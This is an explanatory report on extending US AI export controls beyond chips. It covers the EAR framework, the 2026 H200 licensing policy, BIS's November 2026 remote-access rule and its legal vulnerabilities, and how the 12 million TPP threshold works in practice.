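# Extending AI export controls beyond chips to firmware, design software, cloud access and toolkits

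## How export controls work and what lies around the chip

Export controls are laws that require sellers to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to certain foreign places or people. States use them to keep rivals from acquiring weapons and "dual-use" technology, which has both civilian and military uses. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls dual-use technology through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. In October 2022, BIS extended these controls to the advanced chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models.

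A chip has to cross a border to reach a foreign buyer, so officials can refuse the export license or stop the chip at the border. But a chip needs software to work, and a foreign company can use one without possessing it by renting time on a machine in someone else's data center. Governments therefore also try to impose access controls, which are legal or technical measures that limit a restricted party's use of a technology when no physical item is shipped to that party. Most of the technology and most of the rules are American.

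### The basic legal terms

The EAR apply mainly to items, which do not include services. An item is a commodity (a physical good), software, or technology, which in this law means technical information such as a design or a manufacturing recipe. If Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, sells a server to a firm in Singapore, it is selling an item. If the Singapore firm keeps the server and runs a customer's calculations on it for a fee, it is selling a service.

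BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States in any manner, including sending a file over the internet. Releasing technology or source code (the form of a program that people write and read) to a foreign person inside the United States also counts, as a "deemed export", but releasing object code (the form that machines run) does not. BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* defines a reexport as a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another, and its *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* defines an in-country transfer as a change in the end use or end user of an item within one foreign country. For example, a server can be exported from California to Singapore, reexported to Malaysia, and then transferred there from a bank to a cloud company. Each step may require a US license. If the server only passes through Singapore on its way to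 Malaysia, the shipment counts as an export to Malaysia.

US law covers the later steps because BIS's jurisdiction follows the item. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the rules cover everything located in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, and foreign-made goods with more than a minimum share of controlled US content. That minimum is usually 25 percent by value, but it is 10 percent for a few destinations under the strictest controls, and some goods are covered if they contain any controlled US content. The rules do not cover software published without restrictions on further distribution, with a few exceptions such as certain encryption software. This exclusion is important for programming tools, many of which are open source.

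The foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction further, to goods that may contain nothing American. A foreign-made product can come under the EAR if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment, including testing equipment, is itself such a direct product. There are several of these rules, each covering certain products for certain destinations or customers. Because advanced chip factories everywhere have relied on American tools, the rules let Washington restrict chips that an Asian factory makes for an Asian customer.

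Not every sale of an item subject to the EAR needs a license, which is BIS's permission for a transaction. The requirement depends on the item, its destination, its recipient and its intended use. BIS sorts sensitive items by their technical characteristics on the Commerce Control List. It also keeps the Entity List, a public register of foreign companies, institutes and individuals to whom suppliers may send specified items only under license. End-use controls depend on what an item will be used for, wherever it goes, and can cover items that are not on the Control List. In *Conforming Changes to Certain End-User/End-Use Based Controls in the EAR* (2008), BIS gave their purpose as stopping items, listed or not, when there is an unacceptable risk that they will serve weapons proliferation. Under some of these controls, once BIS informs a company that it needs a license, the company must halt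 even a shipment already in transit.

BIS reviews license applications under stated policies. An applicant facing a presumption of denial should expect a refusal, while in case-by-case review BIS and other agencies weigh the particular sale. The EAR also cover a few activities that don't involve the transfer of an item, mainly support by US persons for nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons and for certain military-intelligence users.

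Sanctions are a separate system, which the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs under statutes such as the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. They restrict dealings with a country, company or person, whereas export controls follow an item. Sanctions can therefore forbid services as well as shipments. If OFAC has blocked a company, an American cloud provider cannot legally rent it a server in Virginia, even though nothing leaves the country. The two systems overlap, so a firm with a BIS license may still have to satisfy OFAC.

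### One chip, from design to use

Companies use Nvidia's H200 chip both to train AI models and to run them. Engineers design chips like this with electronic design automation (EDA) software, which they use to draw, simulate and check a circuit before manufacturing. American companies sell most of the leading tools, usually under time-limited licenses that a digital key unlocks. By restricting this software, a government can act before a competing chip exists.

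TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, makes the chip for Nvidia in Taiwan, as The Standard's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* noted. Contract chipmakers, or foundries, are a natural point of control because very few can produce the most advanced chips and because BIS can reach them through the foreign direct product rule and the machines they buy.

The finished chip needs firmware, the low-level software stored in a device that starts it and controls how its hardware behaves. It also needs a driver, the program that lets a computer's operating system run the chip. The manufacturer keeps issuing new versions of both after the sale, which in principle gives it some control over chips it no longer owns. Programmers rarely work at that level. They use an AI toolkit, the set of compilers, libraries and frameworks for writing programs for AI chips, such as Nvidia's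 CUDA or the open-source PyTorch. A fast chip is hard to use with a poor toolkit, so toolkits are a tempting target for export controls, but copies of the popular ones are already on computers all over the world.

Large buyers install H200s by the thousand in data centers. Some use the chips themselves, while others sell infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which means renting out raw computing power, storage or networking over the internet. A customer in Shanghai can upload a program and its data to a data center in Malaysia, run a training job for a month and download the result. This is called remote access, the use of a chip's computing power over a network by someone who does not hold the chip. The definitions of export and reexport fit this transaction badly because they were written for shipments and transmissions, and here the chip neither moves nor changes owner.

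A customer who downloads an AI model receives its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. A developer can also keep the weights on its own machines and sell access to the model, so users receive only its answers.

A toolkit or a set of model weights is a file, and once a foreign user has a copy, nobody can take it back. Rented computing power stops when the provider stops supplying it, so it is easier to withdraw than a chip that has already been exported, provided someone knows who the customer is.

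### The hardware controls as of December 2026

BIS imposed its first broad controls on AI chips on October 7, 2022. According to BIS (2023), the controls required licenses for certain advanced chips and for computers containing them, and included an end-use control on supercomputers. They also covered the machines essential to making advanced chips, and the development and production of such chips and machines. BIS said it aimed to restrict China's military modernization and its ability to violate human rights. In January 2023 it extended the controls to Macau because goods might be diverted from there to the mainland.

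In October 2023 BIS controlled more types of chipmaking equipment and extended the requirements to all of Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A companion rule tightened the limits on chips to cover the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed for China to stay under the 2022 limits.

Many commenters on the 2022 rule told BIS that controls other countries did not share would hurt American firms and fail anyway, because foreign companies would "design out" US products to escape the EAR. BIS replied that the security concern could not wait for a multilateral agreement, and that it had refined the rule to reduce the incentive to avoid US products. The dispute has continued, and the Trump administration later made a commercial argument for allowing better chips into China. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises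 License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that controlled sales of the H200 "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales to China of the H20, an Nvidia chip weaker than the H200, and in July it agreed to let them resume. Nvidia and its American rival AMD then agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue, according to the Czech news report *Nvidia výrazně navýšila tržby i zisk, investoři mají přesto obavy* (iDNES.cz). On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200.

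BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15, 2026. It moved applications for exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for chips with total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of computing power, below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify. The applicant must show that the sale will not delay orders from US customers or divert factory capacity from them. Exports of each chip model to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received, measured in aggregate TPP, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment.

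The easing covers only exports from the United States, so an H200 from Taiwan has to enter the country on its way to China, and The Standard reported a 25 percent tariff on that entry. Direct shipments from Taiwan to China still face a presumption of denial. So do sales to a restricted company (one with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's, in Macau or a D:5 country) for a site somewhere else. A Chinese firm is therefore more likely to get a license for H200s in Shenzhen than in Malaysia.

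Several license conditions cover people who use the chips remotely. To keep military and blacklisted users out, the buyer must run know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the product. The applicant must give BIS a list of intended IaaS users who are, or whose ultimate parent is, in China, Russia, Iran or five other named places. A buyer that rents out the chips needs BIS's agreement to pass model weights trained on them to anyone not disclosed in the license application. BIS could require all this because it could withhold the shipment. It has no such leverage over chips that are already in a foreign data center and free of license conditions. The agency began to address this gap with its rule on remote access, in force since November 19, 2026 (the November 2026 rule).

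The January policy's practical effect depended on Beijing as well as Washington. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* reported a House Foreign Affairs Committee finding that the administration had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Many of the chips seem never to have arrived. The Standard reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November because China, which wants to depend less on US technology, had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had obtained around 10,000 each.

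On November 17, 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper-generation chips, including the H200, to China. Sales of all licensed Hopper products had come to $2.4 billion in the previous quarter, about 2 percent of Nvidia's revenue, as CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reported. Nvidia has not disclosed the H200's share. Kress gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent. Nvidia made this decision itself, while US licensing policy still allowed the sales. The newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained under a US ban.

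Congress may soon write part of that ban into law. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, Maggie Eastland reported for Bloomberg on December 4, 2026. It also includes terms against Chinese use of US chips through overseas data centers; the White House added these terms, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The act is part of the annual defense bill, which had not passed as of December 5, 2026. The last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed gave it on December 3.

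Controls on what lies around the chip raise three questions. Can a government control access when it has no shipment to stop? What must the companies that provide access find out, and what must they then do? How do the results compare with those of stopping shipments?

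## Finding a legal basis when nothing is shipped

In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion (a written answer to a question about how the EAR apply) on companies that rent out computing capacity over a network. BIS concluded that the EAR do not cover this service because the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted by the law firm WilmerHale in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

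BIS reaffirmed this position in 2014. It took a similar view of controlled software on American servers, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A foreign engineer could use such a program over the internet without this counting as an export, as long as she could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

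Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* notes that cloud companies have built their compliance systems on this understanding for nearly twenty years. That understanding mattered much more after October 2022, when Chinese companies could no longer buy the best AI chips but could apparently still rent them abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Before the November 2026 rule, BIS issued guidance warning that some remote access by restricted companies could trigger the EAR's "catch-all" end-use controls, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

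American officials and legislators have tried three ways to close the gap. Members of Congress have proposed a law that would give BIS power over remote access itself. BIS has attached a condition to the chips that data centers use. It has also announced that one of its older rules already covered some remote access services.

### Asking Congress for the power

The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 statute behind the EAR, to let BIS regulate remote access as well as exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, after passing an earlier version, H.R. 8152, in the previous Congress. When the earlier version passed, the law firm Akin Gump explained in *Remote Access Bill Passes House* that US law let the government regulate the export of advanced chips but not remote access to them.

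Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced S. 3519 in the Senate in December 2025. Their announcement, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025), similarly says the problem is that the 2018 statute "does not explicitly address remote access".

The two bills define remote access differently. The House bill defines it as a foreign person's access, through a network connection, to any item subject to the EAR. Baker McKenzie's two examples are IaaS and software as a service, in which a customer uses a finished program on the provider's machines. The Senate text, U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, is narrower because it requires the item to be on the Commerce Control List, the user to be a "foreign person of concern", and the access to run through a "cloud infrastructure service".

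The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has criticized the third limit. Its brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* calls the Senate's definition of cloud infrastructure too narrow and recommends widening it. The definition matters because a provider can sell the same chips' computing power in several forms. It can rent out bare servers by the hour, train a model on the customer's data as a managed service, or sell access to a finished model. If the statute covers only some of these, a provider can move a restricted customer to one it doesn't cover.

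A wide definition also has a drawback. Everything located in the United States is subject to the EAR, so the House text could cover a foreigner's use of very ordinary American software. BIS would still have to write restrictions before any such use was forbidden, but a great many companies would depend on BIS to write them narrowly.

Latham & Watkins reported that the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee after the House vote. According to WilmerHale, it had not become law by November 18, 2026. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless the Senate acts first. The annual defense bill, which has its own terms on Chinese use of overseas data centers, looks like the more likely way for such rules to become law this year.

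### Attaching a condition to the chip

In November 2026, without waiting for the Senate, BIS issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule whose central provision is a new section of the EAR, § 744.24. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips, or servers that contain them, now needs a license if they know that the hardware is going to a data center that provides or will provide "significant" computing power to restricted companies. BIS set the threshold for "significant" at 12 million in aggregate TPP. The requirement applies in every foreign country, and BIS reviews applications case by case.

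The rule is an end-use control, like the one on supercomputers that BIS introduced in 2022. It requires a license to move a chip that will be used for the rental service, but not to provide the service itself. BIS called this a "logical extension of existing controls". A restricted company already needed a license to receive the chips at its own address, and BIS now also controls shipments that would let the company use them remotely.

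The wording "to or for" extends the requirement to indirect access. Suppose a developer in Singapore rents the chips and trains a model for a restricted Chinese company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says that BIS's explanation of the rule treats this as access for the Chinese company, and does the same if the developer merely supplies the company with models. The one exception is computing power used only for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software an online shop uses to rank its products. The exporter must report such an arrangement to BIS.

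The controls described so far depend on BIS having a shipment to license. For chips already abroad, BIS relies on the EAR's definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change of end use. For example, a Malaysian company might rent Nvidia servers to local banks, then replace the banks with a Chinese internet company two years later. The servers haven't moved or changed owners, but BIS counts the change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a transfer, so the Malaysian company needs a license before it makes the switch.

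The duty to get a license falls on whoever holds the chips, including a company that had no part in the original sale, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) pointed out. A supplier that ships without a license must therefore warn the recipient that it will need one if it later puts the chips to the restricted use, according to *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), by the law firm Jones Day.

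WilmerHale doubted that BIS had statutory authority for every part of the rule. In its view, BIS appears to be regulating a service that foreigners provide. Ordinary server rental is not among the few services that the EAR otherwise cover. WilmerHale added that BIS had advocated the Remote Access Security Act, apparently on the premise that it needed a new statute. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, federal judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. BIS would therefore have to persuade them that its reading is the best one, and its support for the Act would make that harder.

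The best reply is that the obligation attaches to the chip. A data center that runs only on chips outside the EAR can rent them to any Chinese company without asking BIS. But the United States has long claimed continuing jurisdiction over controlled chips, and the definition of a transfer already included a change of end use. An agency's support for a bill also doesn't prove that it lacks the power in question. It may want Congress to remove any doubt, and this bill would give BIS more power than it took in November, including power over access to chips inside the United States.

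This reply seems strong for new shipments, because BIS can require a license for the export itself and so can consider what the data center will do with the chips. The change-of-use provision is more open to challenge, because it binds a foreign company that may have received its chips without conditions, and its only basis is a "transfer" in which nothing changes hands. The company could also object that the rule is retroactive. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) confirms that chips already installed abroad can come under the new requirement. But the requirement applies only if the company later switches to a restricted customer, which it can avoid doing.

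BIS's legal basis is weakest for data centers that were already serving restricted companies above the threshold when the rule appeared. Their owners have exported nothing since and have not changed how their chips are used, so there is no transfer to license even under BIS's own definition. BIS still requires them to obtain a license within 90 days of November 19, 2026 (by February 17, 2027) or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale observed that BIS does not identify which prohibition such a license would exempt them from.

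The wording of the threat is consistent with that gap. BIS warns these companies about their next purchases but does not state that carrying on would break the law. The warning may be enough for an operator that plans to expand or to replace its chips every few years, but it has much less force against one that is content to run its current chips until they wear out.

### Reading an old rule broadly

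BIS made its most disputed claim in the preamble, the explanatory text before the regulation. The claim concerns § 744.23(a)(3), which requires a license to send advanced chips anywhere "for an entity" that is a restricted company. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced the phrase in October 2023 and took effect on November 17 of that year.

Many companies understood the control to cover only shipments that a restricted company would receive and use, for instance at a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore. In the preamble, as quoted by Holland & Knight, BIS now maintains that the control "is not, and has never been" limited to such cases. BIS reads it to also cover shipments on behalf of a restricted company, such as one the company bought through someone else, or one to a data center where the company is the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than half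 of the computing power.

If BIS is right, some sales from the past three years were illegal. For example, a supplier that sent chips to Malaysia in 2024, knowing that one Chinese tenant would use most of them, would have needed a license and probably did not apply for one. BIS advises companies in violation to submit a voluntary self-disclosure, which can reduce the penalty.

National Law Review objected that BIS had made its ban retroactive. The 2023 rule did not expressly extend the phrase "for an entity" to supplying computing power as a service. In 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce restrictions on AI models that would have curbed such services to China. Companies could reasonably have taken that announcement as permission.

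Other law firms had read the old rules similarly. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) states that Chinese companies had been able to rent this capacity abroad, and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says the earlier rules "arguably did not prevent" it. Morrison Foerster called BIS's assertions about past deployments "significant but contestable". These firms are not neutral, because they advise the companies that now face the risk. But the sponsors of the Remote Access Security Act had no such clients, and they also wrote as if the law had a gap.

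BIS has a better answer to this than its critics allow. The 2009 opinion and BIS's reading of § 744.23 can both be correct, because the opinion was about the company that rents out computing power and § 744.23 is about the company that ships the chips. A data center exports nothing when it runs a Chinese customer's program, but a supplier that sends 5,000 chips to a hall leased entirely by that customer has, in ordinary English, sent them for that customer. BIS's reading stays fairly close to that ordinary meaning because it applies only when the customer has more than half of the computing power. It doesn't make the new § 744.24 redundant either, because a Chinese tenant with a tenth of a very large data center could exceed the new threshold without being the main user.

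This answer defends BIS's reading of the words, but a company facing a penalty would argue that it had no fair warning of that reading. American courts generally do not let an agency punish someone under an interpretation that a careful reader could not have foreseen, and it is hard to see how anyone in 2024 could have worked out a 50 percent test. BIS would have its best case where contracts or emails show that a buyer was acting for a Chinese tenant from the start. A penalty would be much harder to defend where a supplier merely suspected who the main customer would be. The preamble may still change behavior even if BIS never brings a case, since a company that sold chips to Southeast Asia in 2024 must now decide whether to report as violations sales that its lawyers had told it were legal.

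No court had ruled on any of this by December 5, 2026, and no lawsuit against the rule was publicly known. A direct challenge would be difficult because the 2018 statute exempts BIS's actions under it from the usual provisions for judicial review of agency decisions. A company would probably have to argue that BIS had exceeded its authority under the statute or violated the Constitution, or wait and challenge the rule when defending itself against a penalty.

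BIS had not clarified its position either. The newest entry on BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) was still its November 16 announcement of the rule. Because this is an interim final rule, it took effect before the public could comment. The 60-day comment period ends on January 18 or 19, 2027; the law firms differ because the sixtieth day is a federal holiday. BIS may revise the rule afterwards.

In the announcement, BIS also made the unusual statement that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. WilmerHale took this as a sign that the agencies had disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

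### Data centers inside the United States

A Chinese company can still rent advanced chips in Virginia without triggering § 744.24. The section applies to exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and an in-country transfer can take place only in a foreign country. National Law Review explained that nobody has exported a chip in an American data center, so a change of customer there is not a transfer. BIS's notes to the section likewise refer to a "foreign data center".

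The license requirement depends on where the data center is located, regardless of the operator's nationality. WilmerHale found no exception for foreign data centers that American companies operate. An American cloud provider may therefore need a license to serve a Chinese customer from Malaysia, while § 744.24 lets it serve the same customer from Virginia with the same type of chip. Other laws, especially sanctions, still apply in Virginia.

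A practical reason to treat the two sites differently is that American authorities can search a data center in Virginia, subpoena its records and order its owner to stop. But the danger BIS cites is that Chinese customers could train models that help with weapons or cyberattacks, and the result of a training run does not depend on where the chips are. If the rule works as BIS intends, some Chinese demand may move to the United States.

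This gap exists because BIS attached the control to the movement of chips, and BIS could not easily have closed it. The Remote Access Security Act could close it. The Senate's definition depends on the user's location and covers access "from a location outside the United States" to a controlled item somewhere else, so it would include a user in Shanghai using a chip in Virginia.

### The rest of the November 2026 rule

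BIS went back to an ordinary export control for five countries. Since November 19, advanced chips and servers have needed a license to enter Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to be transferred within those countries, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS cited the risk of diversion. It will judge each application partly by how well the country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with BIS, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports.

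The license requirement for chip exports has a much safer legal basis, because a chip crosses a border and BIS can stop it. The requirement also supports the control on remote access, because BIS learns about a data center in Malaysia before the chips arrive and can make the license conditional on who will use them, as it did in January for H200 sales to China. An American company's data center in Malaysia is not subject to this requirement, but it is still subject to § 744.24.

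The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the five. BIS also threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system. It threatened to put foreign companies that take part in evasion on the Entity List.

In July 2026, BIS announced that it had moved the United Arab Emirates into a more trusted group of countries and allowed its government and certain companies to receive AI chips without a license. Shipments to other buyers there need a license under the November rule, Holland & Knight reported.

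BIS also dealt with Chinese companies that design their own chips and have them made abroad. A foundry that receives an order for an advanced logic chip must presume it is a controlled data center chip unless the foundry can show otherwise. The new rule limits the ways to rebut that presumption based on where the designer or its parent is headquartered. Designers outside Taiwan and a group of trusted countries cannot obtain "authorized" status. Holland & Knight expected this to cause immediate disruption in Israel for any firm that BIS had not already approved.

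Finally, BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration had published it on January 15, 2025, in its last week. The rule would have required a license to export advanced chips to any country, with easier terms for some, and it created the first control on the weights of the most advanced closed AI models. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

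The text stayed in the EAR for another eighteen months, and companies were unsure which parts still applied because some parts repeated older BIS guidance. The rescission removes the worldwide license requirement, the control on model weights, the special approval BIS had created for data centers abroad, and a license exception for small orders. Morrison Foerster noted that BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which lets BIS apply § 744.24 to chips made in Taiwan that have never been in the United States.

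## Setting the threshold for rented computing power

If § 744.24 had no minimum, a supplier would need a license whenever a foreign data center rented a single advanced chip to a Chinese shop. BIS therefore set a minimum of 12 million aggregate TPP for rented computing power, using a unit it had developed to rate single chips.

### From one chip to a cluster

TPP measures how much arithmetic a chip can do per second at its theoretical peak. BIS counts multiply-accumulates, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Neural networks consist largely of such steps. The formula is:

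TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulates a chip can perform per second at its peak, and the bit length is the number of bits in each number the chip multiplies. The factor of 2 is there because engineers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations.

Nvidia's H100, the predecessor of the H200, can perform 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 494.75 × 16, or 15,832. The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but the bit length is half as long, so the TPP is the same. If the formula left out the bit length, a chip's TPP would double whenever programmers switched to numbers half as long. Where two formats give different TPPs, BIS uses the higher one.

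A single chip comes under the strictest controls at a TPP of 4,800, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), and some chips do at 1,600. For rented computing power, BIS adds up the TPP of all the advanced chips that restricted companies can use. BIS did not say how much hardware 12 million represents, so National Law Review made its own estimates:

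| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 chips (95 eight-chip servers) |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 chips |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 chips |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 chips |
| GB200 rack (72 B200s) | 2,592,000 | 5 racks |
| GB300 rack (72 B300s) | 3,888,000 | 4 racks |

The B300's score is 50 percent higher than the B200's only because the B300 is faster on 4-bit numbers, which are useful mainly for running models. The two chips are about equally fast on 8-bit numbers, so a customer who trains with 8-bit numbers gets a third less computing power under the limit by renting B300s than by renting B200s. The GB300 estimate is uncertain because Nvidia has advertised a higher 4-bit speed for the rack version of the chip than for the server version. At the higher speed, three racks would exceed the limit.

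ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* called the new limit "a very small cluster's worth of compute". Ninety-five H100 servers draw about 1 megawatt at full load, whereas BIS guidance from May 2025 had told exporters to look out for data centers above 10 megawatts. But that guidance concerned the size of the whole site, and the new limit applies only to the part that restricted companies use.

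### Chips at more than one site

Suppose a Malaysian provider rents a Chinese company 500 H100s in each of two buildings. Each rental comes to 7.9 million TPP, for a total of 15.8 million. BIS adds them together if the buildings are "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster described as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The links can be physical or digital.

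Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) joins the three functions with "or" instead of "and". If any one of them were enough, two sites that only copied backup files to each other might count as linked, and many cloud companies would have to treat all their sites in a region as one data center. The phrase "as a unified whole" supports the narrower reading, because sites that only exchange backups don't run as one system.

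The distance between data centers doesn't determine whether they count as one cluster. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a commercial system that joins two data centers 83 kilometers apart by optical fiber and presents them to customers as a single cluster. Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing networks for the same purpose, according to *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

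Morrison Foerster suggested that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power they sell to restricted companies from the rest. An operator could also use separation to sell more to those companies. Ten unconnected sites could each rent 700 H100s to the same Chinese company, for a total of 111 million TPP, without any site exceeding the limit. BIS could argue that the customer had linked the sites by using them as one system, but the operator might not know the customer had done so.

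### The amount and the share

The 50 percent test, which BIS reads into the older § 744.23, depends on a restricted company's share of the data center. It and the 12 million limit can give opposite results:

| | Small site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| H100s installed | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| H100s rented to one Chinese-owned company | 600 | 800 |
| Aggregate TPP rented | 9.5 million | 12.7 million |
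| Share of the site | 60 percent | 8 percent |
| Over 12 million TPP? | No | Yes |
| Over 50 percent? | Yes | No |

A supplier who knows these facts needs a license in both cases. For a single customer, the two tests set the same threshold at a site with 24 million TPP, or about 1,516 H100s, because half of that is 12 million. At smaller sites, the 50 percent test takes effect first. It has no minimum size, so it would apply to a company that rented six chips in a room of ten. The smaller rental may also be treated more harshly, because a sale that BIS regards as made for a restricted company would probably face a presumption of denial instead of case-by-case review.

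The operator of the small site could pass the 50 percent test by installing 200 more chips for other customers. The Chinese company would keep the same computing power, which would then be exactly half of the site's total. Adding chips for others doesn't help with the 12 million limit, because BIS counts only what restricted companies can use.

The share is harder to calculate when a site is partly empty. If a Chinese company rents 350 chips at a site with 1,000, and other customers rent 250, it rents 35 percent of the installed chips but 58 percent of those in use. BIS's phrase "total compute" more naturally means everything installed. If it meant only the chips in use, a new data center could fail the test merely because its first customer was Chinese.

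It is also unclear whether the 12 million limit applies to each restricted company or to all of them together. BIS's explanation of the rule refers to "companies" in one passage and "an entity" in another. Katten described the limit as applying to "a" company, while WilmerHale described BIS as counting the access that restricted companies receive. If three unrelated Chinese companies rented equal parts of a site with 900 H100s, each would have 4.7 million TPP and a third of the site. If BIS applied both tests to each company separately, the site would need no license, even though all its customers were Chinese and had 14.2 million TPP between them. That would defeat the purpose of the rule, so a cautious operator should count its restricted customers together.

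The scope of the 90-day deadline for data centers that already served restricted companies is also uncertain, because BIS did not define "significant" computing power for that deadline. WilmerHale thought BIS probably meant the 12 million limit. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warned in *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) that the rule does not specify which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days.

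### What 12 million TPP can train

Dividing 12 million by 16 gives the equivalent speed on 16-bit numbers, which is 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data or for each other, so 40 percent of the peak is a reasonable assumption. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, a customer at the limit, with about 758 H100s, could perform 7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6, or roughly 2.3 × 10^24, operations.

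The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, with 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. The H800 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, so a customer with 758 H100s would need about five months to match that, although DeepSeek's figure leaves out its earlier experiments. Judging by the size of the model and its training data, the training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 operations for Llama 3.1 405B, released the same year, which is 16 times what the customer could do in 90 days. The research group Epoch AI estimated about 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4 (2025), more than 200 times the customer's 90-day total.

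A customer just under the limit therefore couldn't train a leading model from scratch in any useful time, but it could train a smaller one, adapt an existing large model, or run one for many users. BIS cited both training and running advanced models as reasons for the rule. The low limit is easier to justify for running them, because a group that wants AI for cyberattacks can download a capable open model instead of training its own. A low limit also makes it harder for a customer to combine several small rentals into a large amount of computing power.

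This number will become harder to justify over time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. If that continued for two years, a customer could do with 12 million TPP what takes 96 million today. Over the same period, ordinary businesses will probably rent more computing power as they use more AI. BIS would then miss dangerous projects more often and require more licenses for harmless ones, unless it changed both the number and the way it distinguishes customers.

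### What a capacity limit misses

The limit applies to how much computing power a customer can use at one time, regardless of how long the rental lasts. The wording that National Law Review quotes, "is providing or will provide access", contains no minimum period. A Chinese company could rent 757 H100s for a year (6.6 million chip-hours) without exceeding the limit, but would exceed it by renting 800 for one day (19,200 chip-hours).

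TPP also doesn't measure how quickly chips exchange data. In a large training run, thousands of chips must constantly share results, so 758 chips on a fast network are much more useful than 758 scattered across a provider's sites. BIS included the speed of connections between chips in its October 2022 controls. Nvidia responded by slowing those connections to make the A800 and H800, and BIS dropped this condition a year later. DeepSeek used H800s to train V3. A limit based on arithmetic alone is therefore cruder but harder for chipmakers to design around.

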